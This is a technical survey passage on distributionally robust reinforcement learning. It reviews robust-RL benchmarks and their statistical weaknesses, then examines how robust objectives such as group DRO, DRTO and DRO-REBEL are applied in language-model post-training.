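For nonlinear systems, Fickinger and colleagues analyse a method that uses recordings from the real machine to choose the distribution. It fits a Gaussian distribution over the simulator's parameters, with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, by maximising the likelihood of the recorded transitions:

$$\max_{m,\Sigma}\;\sum_i\log\,\mathbb E_{\omega\sim\mathcal N(m,\Sigma)}\left[P_\omega(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\right].$$

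The policy then trains on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution. In earlier experiments, policies trained with variants of this method transferred better than those trained with uniform ranges set by hand.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the data grow, provided that some setting of the simulator matches the real system and the data are sufficient to distinguish it from other settings. The second condition may fail if, for example, the robot's feet never slipped during the recording, because many friction values may then explain the data equally well. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain the data. For continuous states, the proof also assumes that the next state has a bounded probability density, which rules out a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo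 unless the engineer adds noise.

An engineer cannot tell from this kind of convergence how many transitions are enough or how well the resulting policy will perform. In the limit, the covariance is zero, so every simulator drawn is the same and the policy trains on a single estimated system. That is ideal if the robot never changes, but the policy gets no training on the variation that would make it robust to joint wear or a load picked up after the recording.

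## What the benchmarks show

Research groups long tested robust methods on tasks and disturbances they chose themselves, which made their scores hard to compare. Since 2024, shared benchmarks have put many methods through the same tests. They provide much evidence about how trained policies perform when the robot is altered, but little about algorithms with sample-complexity theorems, because hardly any of those algorithms were tested.

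### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

The suite Zouitine and colleagues released in June 2024 has six MuJoCo tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, a humanoid that has to stand up, and an inverted pendulum. In each task, one to three physical parameters can vary (at most two for the pendulum), but they stay fixed during an episode. The test environments form an evenly spaced grid over the parameter ranges. A policy's worst-case score is its lowest average return at any grid point, and its average-case score is the mean over the whole grid.

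The tested parameter ranges are wide. Ant's front left leg has a nominal mass of 0.04, and the tests go up to 3, 75 times as heavy. With ten values per parameter, neighbouring values are about 0.3 apart, so hardly any tested robot resembles the nominal one. Hopper's nominal torso mass is 3.53, but its range stops at 3.0, so the nominal robot is outside the uncertainty set, whereas the theorems put it at the centre.

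The published comparison covers every task except the pendulum, with three uncertain parameters each, five million training steps and ten random seeds. TD3 trained only on the nominal robot. If $v$ is a method's return, its normalised score is

$$\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}\right|},$$

so TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 by construction. On Walker, for example, the worst-case returns were 114 for TD3, 2,214 for M2TD3 and 1,318 for domain randomization, which gives domain randomization a score of 0.57. The averages over the five tasks were:

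| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| Action-robust training | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

Domain randomization led on average performance, as expected, because that is what it optimises. RARL did better than TD3 in the worst case but worse on average. Zouitine and colleagues take this as a sign that robust training can produce policies of little practical use. RARL also learned slowly and levelled off only near the end of training on Walker.

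A score of 1 can still mean a poor policy. M2TD3's worst-case return on Hopper was 274, while *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses 3,234 as the return of an expert policy on the unaltered robot.

### What ten seeds can show

Each figure after the ± sign is the average of the five tasks' standard deviations across seeds. The difference between M2TD3 and domain randomization in the worst case, 0.48, is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. The raw returns show which tasks support a conclusion:

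| Task | M2TD3, worst case | Domain randomization, worst case | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,323 ± 649 | 20 ± 395 | 9.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,032 ± 410 | 2,211 ± 916 | −0.6 |
| Hopper | 274 ± 132 | 245 ± 167 | 0.4 |
| Humanoid standing up | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 0.6 |
| Walker | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 1,318 ± 778 | 1.8 |

M2TD3 is clearly better on Ant and perhaps on Walker. On the other three tasks, the data do not show which method is better. Zouitine and colleagues warn that high variance rules out statistical conclusions in many of the environments. If the observed difference on the humanoid task is real, each method would need about 120 seeds for the difference to reach two standard errors.

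The humanoid task also distorts the averages. M2TD3 beat TD3 there by 7,324 points, with a standard error of about 9,300, so the experiment does not show that M2TD3 is better. The other methods' scores on the task are measured in units of this uncertain gap. Action-robust training had a return 25% below TD3's, which gave it a score of −2.22. Without the humanoid task, action-robust training's overall worst-case score would be −0.18 instead of −0.58.

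Taking the minimum over a large grid also biases the result downward. In the 1,000-point version of this test, each grid point gets five episodes. If a policy had the same expected return at every point and its returns were normally distributed, the lowest of the 1,000 averages would fall about 1.45 single-episode standard deviations below the true value. The test therefore underestimates a policy's worst-case return, especially when its returns vary widely between episodes. Rerunning the worst few settings with fresh episodes would remove most of this bias.

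A less noisy alternative is the average return over the worst tenth of the environments, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.9. *Fast and Robust* (2025) uses it to compare ways of choosing training environments. On this measure, its method beat ordinary average-return training by 73% on LunarLander and by more than 8% on two robot-arm tasks.

### Later scores on these tasks

The 2024 ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Within months IWOCS had about twice M2TD3's average score, although most of that lead came from Hopper. The raw results that Zouitine and colleagues published with IWOCS show how much a ranking depends on the implementation. On Ant with three uncertain parameters, RARL had the lowest worst-case return of the seven methods, well below domain randomization. RARL had beaten domain randomization on the same task in the suite, but that version was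 built on TD3, while the IWOCS comparison used one built on DDPG, TD3's predecessor.

Optimising the worst case directly does not always give the best worst case. Tanabe and colleagues made a softer version of M2TD3 that optimises the worst case less strictly to improve average performance. On HalfCheetah with three parameters, its worst-case return was 65% higher than M2TD3's, though the difference is under two standard errors.

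*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports higher and more stable returns than M2TD3 and domain randomization when physical parameters change at test time. Its approach builds on a non-adversarial method that trains with a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, and also outperforms that method. The second comparison is more useful because it separates the adversary's contribution from the diffusion model's.

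The best width for domain randomization also depends on the test. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) trained policies with four widths of randomization and found that a narrow range often helped on robots close to the nominal one, while wider ranges could undo part of the gain. A policy trained on legs of up to 75 times the normal weight suits the 2024 grid, but may be a poor choice for a robot that is 5% too heavy.

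### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of disturbance. It has over sixty tasks, including walking, handling objects, and multi-agent control. Users can corrupt the observations, rewards or actions, or alter the environment, for instance by changing gravity or the length of a robot's limbs. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and one adversary is a language model that receives the current state and reward and returns a falsified state.

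The first experiments used two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, without robust training. On HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. PPO's return fell quickly as the noise grew, especially if it had trained without noise, and SAC also performed worse. On Ant, false observations from the language model hurt PPO more than uniform noise from the same range.

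They then tested four robust methods:

- **OMPO** aims to cope with dynamics that change during learning. Its return dropped significantly when Ant's gravity swung between about 9.8 and 19.6 and the wind varied, and again when Hopper's torso and foot changed length.
- **RSC** alters details of its recorded experience that appear not to affect the reward, so that the policy stops relying on accidental correlations.
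- **ATLA** trains against an adversary that falsifies observations.
- **DBC** learns a description of the state that leaves out irrelevant detail.

The benchmark compared RSC, ATLA and DBC on opening a door and lifting an object. The door's distance and the height of its handle changed together, as did the object's position and colour. RSC's returns were steadier than those of the other two, but it trained less efficiently. The comparison somewhat favours RSC because RSC was designed to handle such accidental correlations, and because Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi helped develop both RSC and the benchmark.

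These results are training curves from three seeds, and the disturbances were present in both training and testing. They show how well a method learns in a disturbed environment, but not how its policy would perform under a change absent from training.

None of the four robust baselines is an algorithm with a distributionally robust sample-complexity theorem, even though Shi and Chi are leading contributors to that theory and helped prove the matching bounds for total variation (TV) sets. Their absence fits the view that such algorithms do not carry over easily to large tasks, but it is not evidence that they would perform badly, since nobody ran them. The 2024 suite does not test them either. Zouitine and colleagues left out methods that learn only from the nominal kernel because they expected them to perform worse, so the suite cannot test that expectation.

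### A method with a theorem

*RobustRLlib*, which Shi's group released in October 2026, includes one such algorithm, RFQI, the offline method for total-variation uncertainty sets. The library contains 17 robust algorithms. In the main comparison, Chen and colleagues tested 14 of them and six standard algorithms under 220 altered conditions, with five seeds and 20 episodes per condition. On most tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert or other reference policy scores 100. They report averages over conditions but no worst-case score.

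Robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the largest. Some of that lead comes from better base algorithms. Three offline methods that use generative models beat the standard average by 9.8 points but beat IQL, the algorithm they all build on, by only 2.5, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Training time matters too, since ATLA was trained for about five million steps and PPO, its base algorithm, for two million.

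Domain randomization did well again. Built on SAC, it came first among the online methods in one set of tests with altered dynamics, although it had trained on parameter changes of only 10%. (Chen and colleagues abbreviate this combination to DR-SAC, but it has nothing to do with the algorithm of Cui and colleagues.)

RFQI's scores appear only in charts, but the published averages allow an estimate. RFQI is one of three offline methods that together averaged 2.9 points above the standard algorithms' average, the smallest lead of any group. Another of the three, a version of ATLA, scored 3.8 points above IQL, which scored about 7.3 points above the standard average. RFQI and the third method, RORL, must therefore have averaged about one point below the standard average. Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest offline robust method. If it did at least as well as ATLA in these tests, RFQI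 scored roughly 13 points or more below the standard average.

The radius may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.5 on Hopper and 0.3 on HalfCheetah and Walker. In a deterministic simulator, the radius has the same effect as lowering the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, these radii shorten the effective horizon to about two steps on Hopper and three on the others, which is very short for learning to walk.

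### Two different objectives

Even a method that solves the theorists' problem perfectly may do badly on these benchmarks, because they measure something else:

| | Sample-complexity theorems | Zouitine and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Next-state probabilities within a ball | One to three physical parameters | Observations, rewards, actions or dynamics | The same, plus delays and altered scenes |
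| Where the nominal kernel lies | At the centre | Sometimes outside the range | Varies | Usually near the middle of the range |
| Score | Discounted return under the worst kernel | Lowest and mean return on a grid | Mean return, mostly as training curves | Mean of normalised returns |
| Robust methods with such a theorem | All | None | None | RFQI |

Suppose a robot can earn a reward of up to 1 per step and nothing after a fall. A steady policy earns 0.8 per step on every robot in the test grid and never falls. A fast policy earns 1 per step and never falls on the nominal robot, but it falls after 100 steps on the heaviest one. Over 1,000 steps, the worst return on the grid is 800 for the steady policy and 100 for the fast one.

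Now take a TV ball of radius 0.1 around the nominal robot, with $\gamma=0.99$. At every step the adversary can cause a fall with probability 0.1, whatever the policy does. A policy that earns $r$ per step is then worth

$$\frac{r}{1-0.99\times0.9}\approx9.2\,r,$$

which is 9.2 for the fast policy and 7.3 for the steady one. The fast policy is exactly optimal, and an algorithm that returned the steady one would miss a target error of 1. The heavy robot has no influence on the result because, in a deterministic simulator, it lies outside the ball.

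Something similar happened in the suite's own experiments with action-robust training, whose rectangular set also surrounds the nominal kernel. Zouitine and colleagues ran the finished policies against the adversaries they had trained with:

| Task | Return against its own adversary | Average return on the grid | Worst return on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | −819 |
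| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 6 |
| Walker | 5,170 | 1,501 | 16 |

Those adversaries may not have been the strongest possible, but the policies had clearly learned to resist the kind of interference they trained on. This resistance did not help them with a different mass or friction. The score of −0.58 is therefore a poor measure of how well the algorithm solved the adversarial training problem.

### A test that would serve both

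Balancing an inverted pendulum on a cart is a small enough problem that both objectives can be measured on the same policy. The state has four variables, and the action is a single force. Dividing each state variable into 20 intervals and allowing five possible forces gives a table of 160,000 states and 800,000 state–action pairs, which robust value iteration can handle.

The simulator would need some Gaussian noise for a KL ball to be useful. The KL divergence caused by a heavier pole is then half the square of the shift in the next state, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The designer can calculate this divergence for every state, action and mass in the test range, and use the largest value as the radius. Every robot in the test is then inside the uncertainty set, and nobody has to tune the radius on the test results.

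Each algorithm would train on several amounts of data, say from $10^5$ to $10^8$ transitions. Each trained policy would get one score for its exact worst-case value over the ball and another for its lowest return on the grid of masses, confirmed with fresh episodes. Plotting the worst-case value against the amount of data would check the predicted convergence rate. The lowest return would show whether solving the theoretical problem protects against a heavier pole.

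The comparison should include domain randomization with the same number of simulator steps, the robust algorithm with its radius set to zero, and an ordinary algorithm with a smaller discount factor. The last two would test whether the noise or a shorter horizon explains the gains. The exact worst case for Hopper is infeasible to compute, but one could estimate it by training a new adversary, limited to the same ball, against each frozen policy.

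The calculated radius would be informative even before any training. If the heaviest pole shifts the next state by three standard deviations of the noise, the radius has to be 4.5, and the adversary can then guarantee any outcome whose nominal probability is above about 1.1%. A ball large enough to include the real variation might leave no policy with a useful worst-case value, and then more data or a better algorithm would not help.

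## Robust objectives in language-model training

Training language models is probably the largest use of reinforcement learning today. A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, then uses reinforcement learning to improve its answers. The reward may come from a program that checks solutions to maths problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer.

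### A known transition kernel

Text generation fits the definition of an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. The developer therefore knows the transition kernel exactly, both in training and after release. A KL ball around it contains no other kernel, and a TV ball would add only kernels that can replace the text with different text, which is not a realistic danger.

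The developer does not know which prompts users will send, what they will prefer, or where the reward model is wrong. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, like most robust-MDP theory, focus on the opposite case, where rewards are known and transitions are uncertain.

Without uncertain transitions, the worst-case loss no longer compounds with response length. If an adversary could corrupt each of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.1, the whole response would be left unchanged with probability about $10^{-46}$. By contrast, an adversary that can change only a tenth of the prompt mix lowers the average reward by at most a tenth of its range, however long the responses are. The double-sampling problem is also less severe, because a batch contains many prompts from the same distribution.

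A common way to handle an unreliable reward model is to train several and use the lowest score, or the mean score minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution and computes a worst-case expected reward. An adversary shifts the distribution to lower the expected reward, subject to a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence from the original. If the reward is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the result is $m-v/(2\lambda)$, which is the mean-minus-variance rule. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) instead places the uncertainty set around the source of the preference judgements, while the model keeps generating new responses to compare.

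### Reweighting prompts by difficulty

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, start from GRPO, a standard method for training models on maths problems. For each prompt, GRPO generates several responses, here four on average, and gives response $j$ the advantage

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}},$$

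where $\bar r$ is the average reward for that prompt. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely. GRPO treats all prompts alike, so easy problems can dominate training. The robust version divides the prompts into $B$ groups and minimises the loss on the worst mixture of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{b=1}^{B}q_b\,L_b(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $q_b$ is the weight on group $b$ and $L_b$ is its average loss. The algorithm, Prompt-GDRO, repeats four steps:

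1. It tracks how often at least one of eight attempts at each prompt is correct, and sorts the prompts into ten bins by that share.
2. It keeps a moving average $S_b$ of the loss in each bin.
3. It gives each bin the weight $e^{0.65S_b}$, up to a cap of 15.
4. It multiplies the advantages by these weights and updates the model.

The theorem covers an idealised version with fixed groups and bounded losses that are convex in the parameters. With suitable step sizes, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters comes within about $1/\sqrt T$ of the best possible after $T$ updates. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions. The exponential weights replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, which can leave the worst-group loss up to $\log(10)/0.65\approx3.5$ above its minimum. If the loss is the negative of the reward, which lies between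 −1 and 1, this bound is larger than the loss's entire range.

They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,100 maths problems. A second method, Rollout-GDRO, leaves the prompt weights alone but varies the number of responses per prompt from 2 to 12, keeping the average at four. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
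|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 points, or about 10% in relative terms. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and the comparison does not report the spread across seeds.

A worst-case objective probably did not produce these gains. Rollout-GDRO improved the scores just as much, and its theory is about reducing noise in the gradient, not about the worst group. Prompt-GDRO also moved its weight towards bins 6 to 8, which hold prompts that the model solves in 60% to 90% of sets of eight attempts. A true worst-case objective would concentrate on bin 0, but GRPO cannot learn from a prompt when every response is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero and reweighting them has no effect.

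The published loss is also a poor measure of difficulty because advantages average to zero for every prompt. Until the model starts to change, a problem it never solves therefore has the same loss as one it always solves, apart from a small KL penalty. The method seems to work mainly as a curriculum that emphasises problems the model is close to solving reliably.

The most direct test of robustness was a small study on the MATH benchmark, where worst-group accuracy rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. In the main tests, scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, also rose by 1.6 to 5.3 points with Prompt-GDRO. GPQA covers a different subject from the training data, but Panaganti and colleagues did not test distribution shifts systematically.

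In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) study training in which the worst group keeps changing. In their GRPO experiments, it changed about 20 times per 1,000 steps. Their algorithm trains on the data source with the highest plausible loss and treats old measurements as less reliable. For $K$ sources and $T$ steps, the total excess worst-source loss is at most of order $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, so halving the bound on the average excess takes 16 times as many steps. They report better worst-source performance in three kinds of language-model training, but their theorem again requires convex losses.

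### Reweighting parts of a response

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply the worst case within responses. Their method, DRTO, builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a version of PPO that rewards individual tokens as well as the finished response. The token rewards come from a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each update works as follows:

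1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and RTO assigns the token rewards.
2. DRTO cuts each response into at most eight spans, at tokens to which the model had given a probability below 5%.
3. It computes the average PPO loss $L$ of each span.
4. It finds the worst reweighting $Q$ of the spans within a KL or chi-squared ball around their normal weights $P$, and updates the model on the reweighted loss.

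For KL, the fourth step uses the usual dual with the signs reversed, so a span's new weight is proportional to $P\,e^{\eta L}$, where $\eta$ depends on the radius $\rho$. For chi-squared, DRTO uses the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times its standard deviation. Both versions put more weight on spans whose tokens did worse than expected, because those spans have a high loss. The reweighting is mild, since the KL radius of 0.01 lets at most about 7% of the weight move.

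The two theorems show that, for any fixed batch with finite losses, the KL dual is exact and the chi-squared formula is an upper bound, which is exact if it requires no negative weights. They do not address whether training converges, how many samples it needs or how well the model will perform on new prompts. The adversary can only reweight text that the model has just written, so the uncertainty set includes no Spanish if the batch has none.

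Jin and colleagues nevertheless tested such shifts. They trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 maths examples and measured its accuracy on the school-level problems of GSM8K, on the same kind of problems with a different prompt format or in Spanish, and on two harder tests:

| Method | GSM8K | New prompt format | Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 73.2 | 75.2 | 65.6 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
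| RTO | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| DRTO, KL | 77.3 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| DRTO, chi-squared | 78.7 | 79.5 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 |

DRTO never does worse than RTO in these tests, but its advantage does not grow as the test data differ more from the training data. The gain is largest on ordinary GSM8K, the test closest to the training data. From English to Spanish, the robust models lose 9.7 and 11.9 points of accuracy, while RTO loses 7.2. The Spanish scores are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests that the test has 250 problems and that the robust models solved four and two more than RTO. When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K's own training set, DRTO had no advantage over RTO. This is consistent with DRTO helping only when training and test data differ, but each result comes from a single seed.

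The effect of the robust step also depends on the base algorithm. Adding it to plain PPO raised GSM8K accuracy to about 77% but lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 14.2% with chi-squared and 15.8% with KL. In a second experiment, on programming with Qwen3-8B, chi-squared DRTO beat RTO on all three tests. However, ordinary supervised fine-tuning slightly outperformed chi-squared DRTO on two of them, so RTO was a weak baseline there. DRTO added about 16% to RTO's training time on the maths task.

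### Regression to relative reward

The third method, DRO-REBEL, comes with a sample-complexity theorem. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, a paper first released in September 2025, build on REBEL, which turns each policy update into a regression. With a KL penalty on changes to the current policy $\pi_t$, the ideal new policy gives response $a$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_t(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,a)}$. Comparing two responses removes the unknown normalising constant. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities from $\pi_t$ to the new policy, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards, REBEL minimises the squared error

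$$\ell(\theta)=\left(\frac{c_1-c_2}{\eta}-(r_1-r_2)\right)^2.$$

If the first response scores 2 points higher and $\eta=1$, the update should multiply the odds of the first over the second by $e^2\approx7.4$.

In each round, DRO-REBEL does the following:

1. The current model writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm computes the squared error for each pair.
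3. It approximates the worst average error over a ball around the batch. For KL it gives more weight to pairs with large errors, for chi-squared it solves a one-variable problem, and for Wasserstein it adds a penalty on how sensitive the error is to the data.
4. It takes gradient steps on that worst-case error, then starts the next round with the new model.

The theorem bounds the distance between the parameters learned from $n$ pairs and those that exactly solve the same round's robust problem. For KL and Wasserstein sets, the squared distance is at most of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier analyses of robust preference learning gave a bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ on the squared distance, which is still the proved rate for chi-squared sets. At the faster rate, halving the distance takes 4 times as much data instead of 16. This rate has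 the same dependence on $n$ as the rate without robustness.

The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the policy is log-linear, meaning that a response's log-probability is linear in such features up to a normalising constant. It also assumes regularity conditions on the dual and a coverage condition, which requires the differences between paired responses to vary by at least $\kappa$ in every feature direction, in every round and under every distribution in the ball. As training makes a model more consistent, its two responses become more alike and $\kappa$ shrinks.

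The rate $d/n$ also leaves out large factors, some of which depend on $d$. Sahu and Wells limit feature vectors to length 1, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed $4/d$. The Wasserstein bound contains $1/\kappa^2$, so it grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$. With 4,096 features, the width of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the other parameters set to 1, reaching a squared error of 1 under this bound takes about $4\times10^{11}$ pairs per round. The KL constant is exponential in the largest possible loss, similar to the first KL bounds for robust MDPs. Even when the theorem applies, it bounds the error of one regression step, not the final model's reward for a new group of users.

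The experiments test shifts in preferences. In the first, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to express a mixture of anger and fear, then changed the proportions at test time. Non-robust methods steadily lost reward as the proportions moved away from those used in training, while the chi-squared version performed best under these shifts. In the second, robust training helped a 1-billion-parameter Llama model do better on three objectives it had not been trained on, including honesty.

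The third experiment used one source of prompts and scores for training and a different collection of human preferences for testing. It counted a test pair as a win if training had raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and did not compare responses generated by the models. The 8-billion-parameter model won on 78.0% of test pairs after training with chi-squared DRO-REBEL and on 75.0% with REBEL, with reported uncertainties of 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

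### A trial of the robust Bellman operator

None of the three methods uses the robust Bellman operator, but Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) used a robust Bellman version of PPO as a baseline for their own method, DVPO, which predicts a range of possible values for each token. They trained on science questions with noisy rewards and tested on science and maths. The robust Bellman version averaged 36.2%, PPO 37.3% and DVPO 39.6%.

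Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak result to excessive pessimism, because minimum-value targets suppress the signals from good responses. That is plausible, but most of the difference from PPO comes from AIME 2024, a test of only 30 problems, and the robust version did slightly better than PPO on the science questions. The operator was also used in an unusual way, to handle uncertainty in the rewards rather than in the transitions.

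### Two ways to read the results

This work is arguably a transfer of robust-MDP theory. Derman and colleagues analysed robust MDPs in which only the rewards are uncertain. The KL dual reappears almost unchanged. Sahu and Wells prove a sample bound under a coverage condition, much as in the offline theory. Kishan Panaganti led both the work on reasoning models and the work on RFQI.

There is a stronger case that these objectives came from robust optimisation in supervised learning. The group objective comes from a method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced for supervised learning, and Panaganti and colleagues place their work closer to group robustness than to worst-case transitions. DRTO reweights the losses in a batch, and DRO-REBEL turns reinforcement learning into regression and then makes the regression robust. None of the proofs deals with an adversary that acts at every step. Such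 an adversary makes robust MDPs hard and makes their sample bounds grow with a power of the horizon. The one-step dual is the part that carried over to language models, and both robust reinforcement learning and supervised learning already used it.

A language-model agent that runs code or searches the web cannot predict the results, so *PlanU* (2025) models such tasks as MDPs with uncertain transitions. In these tasks, a robust Bellman operator would have transition uncertainty to protect against, but the experiments with the three methods did not include any.
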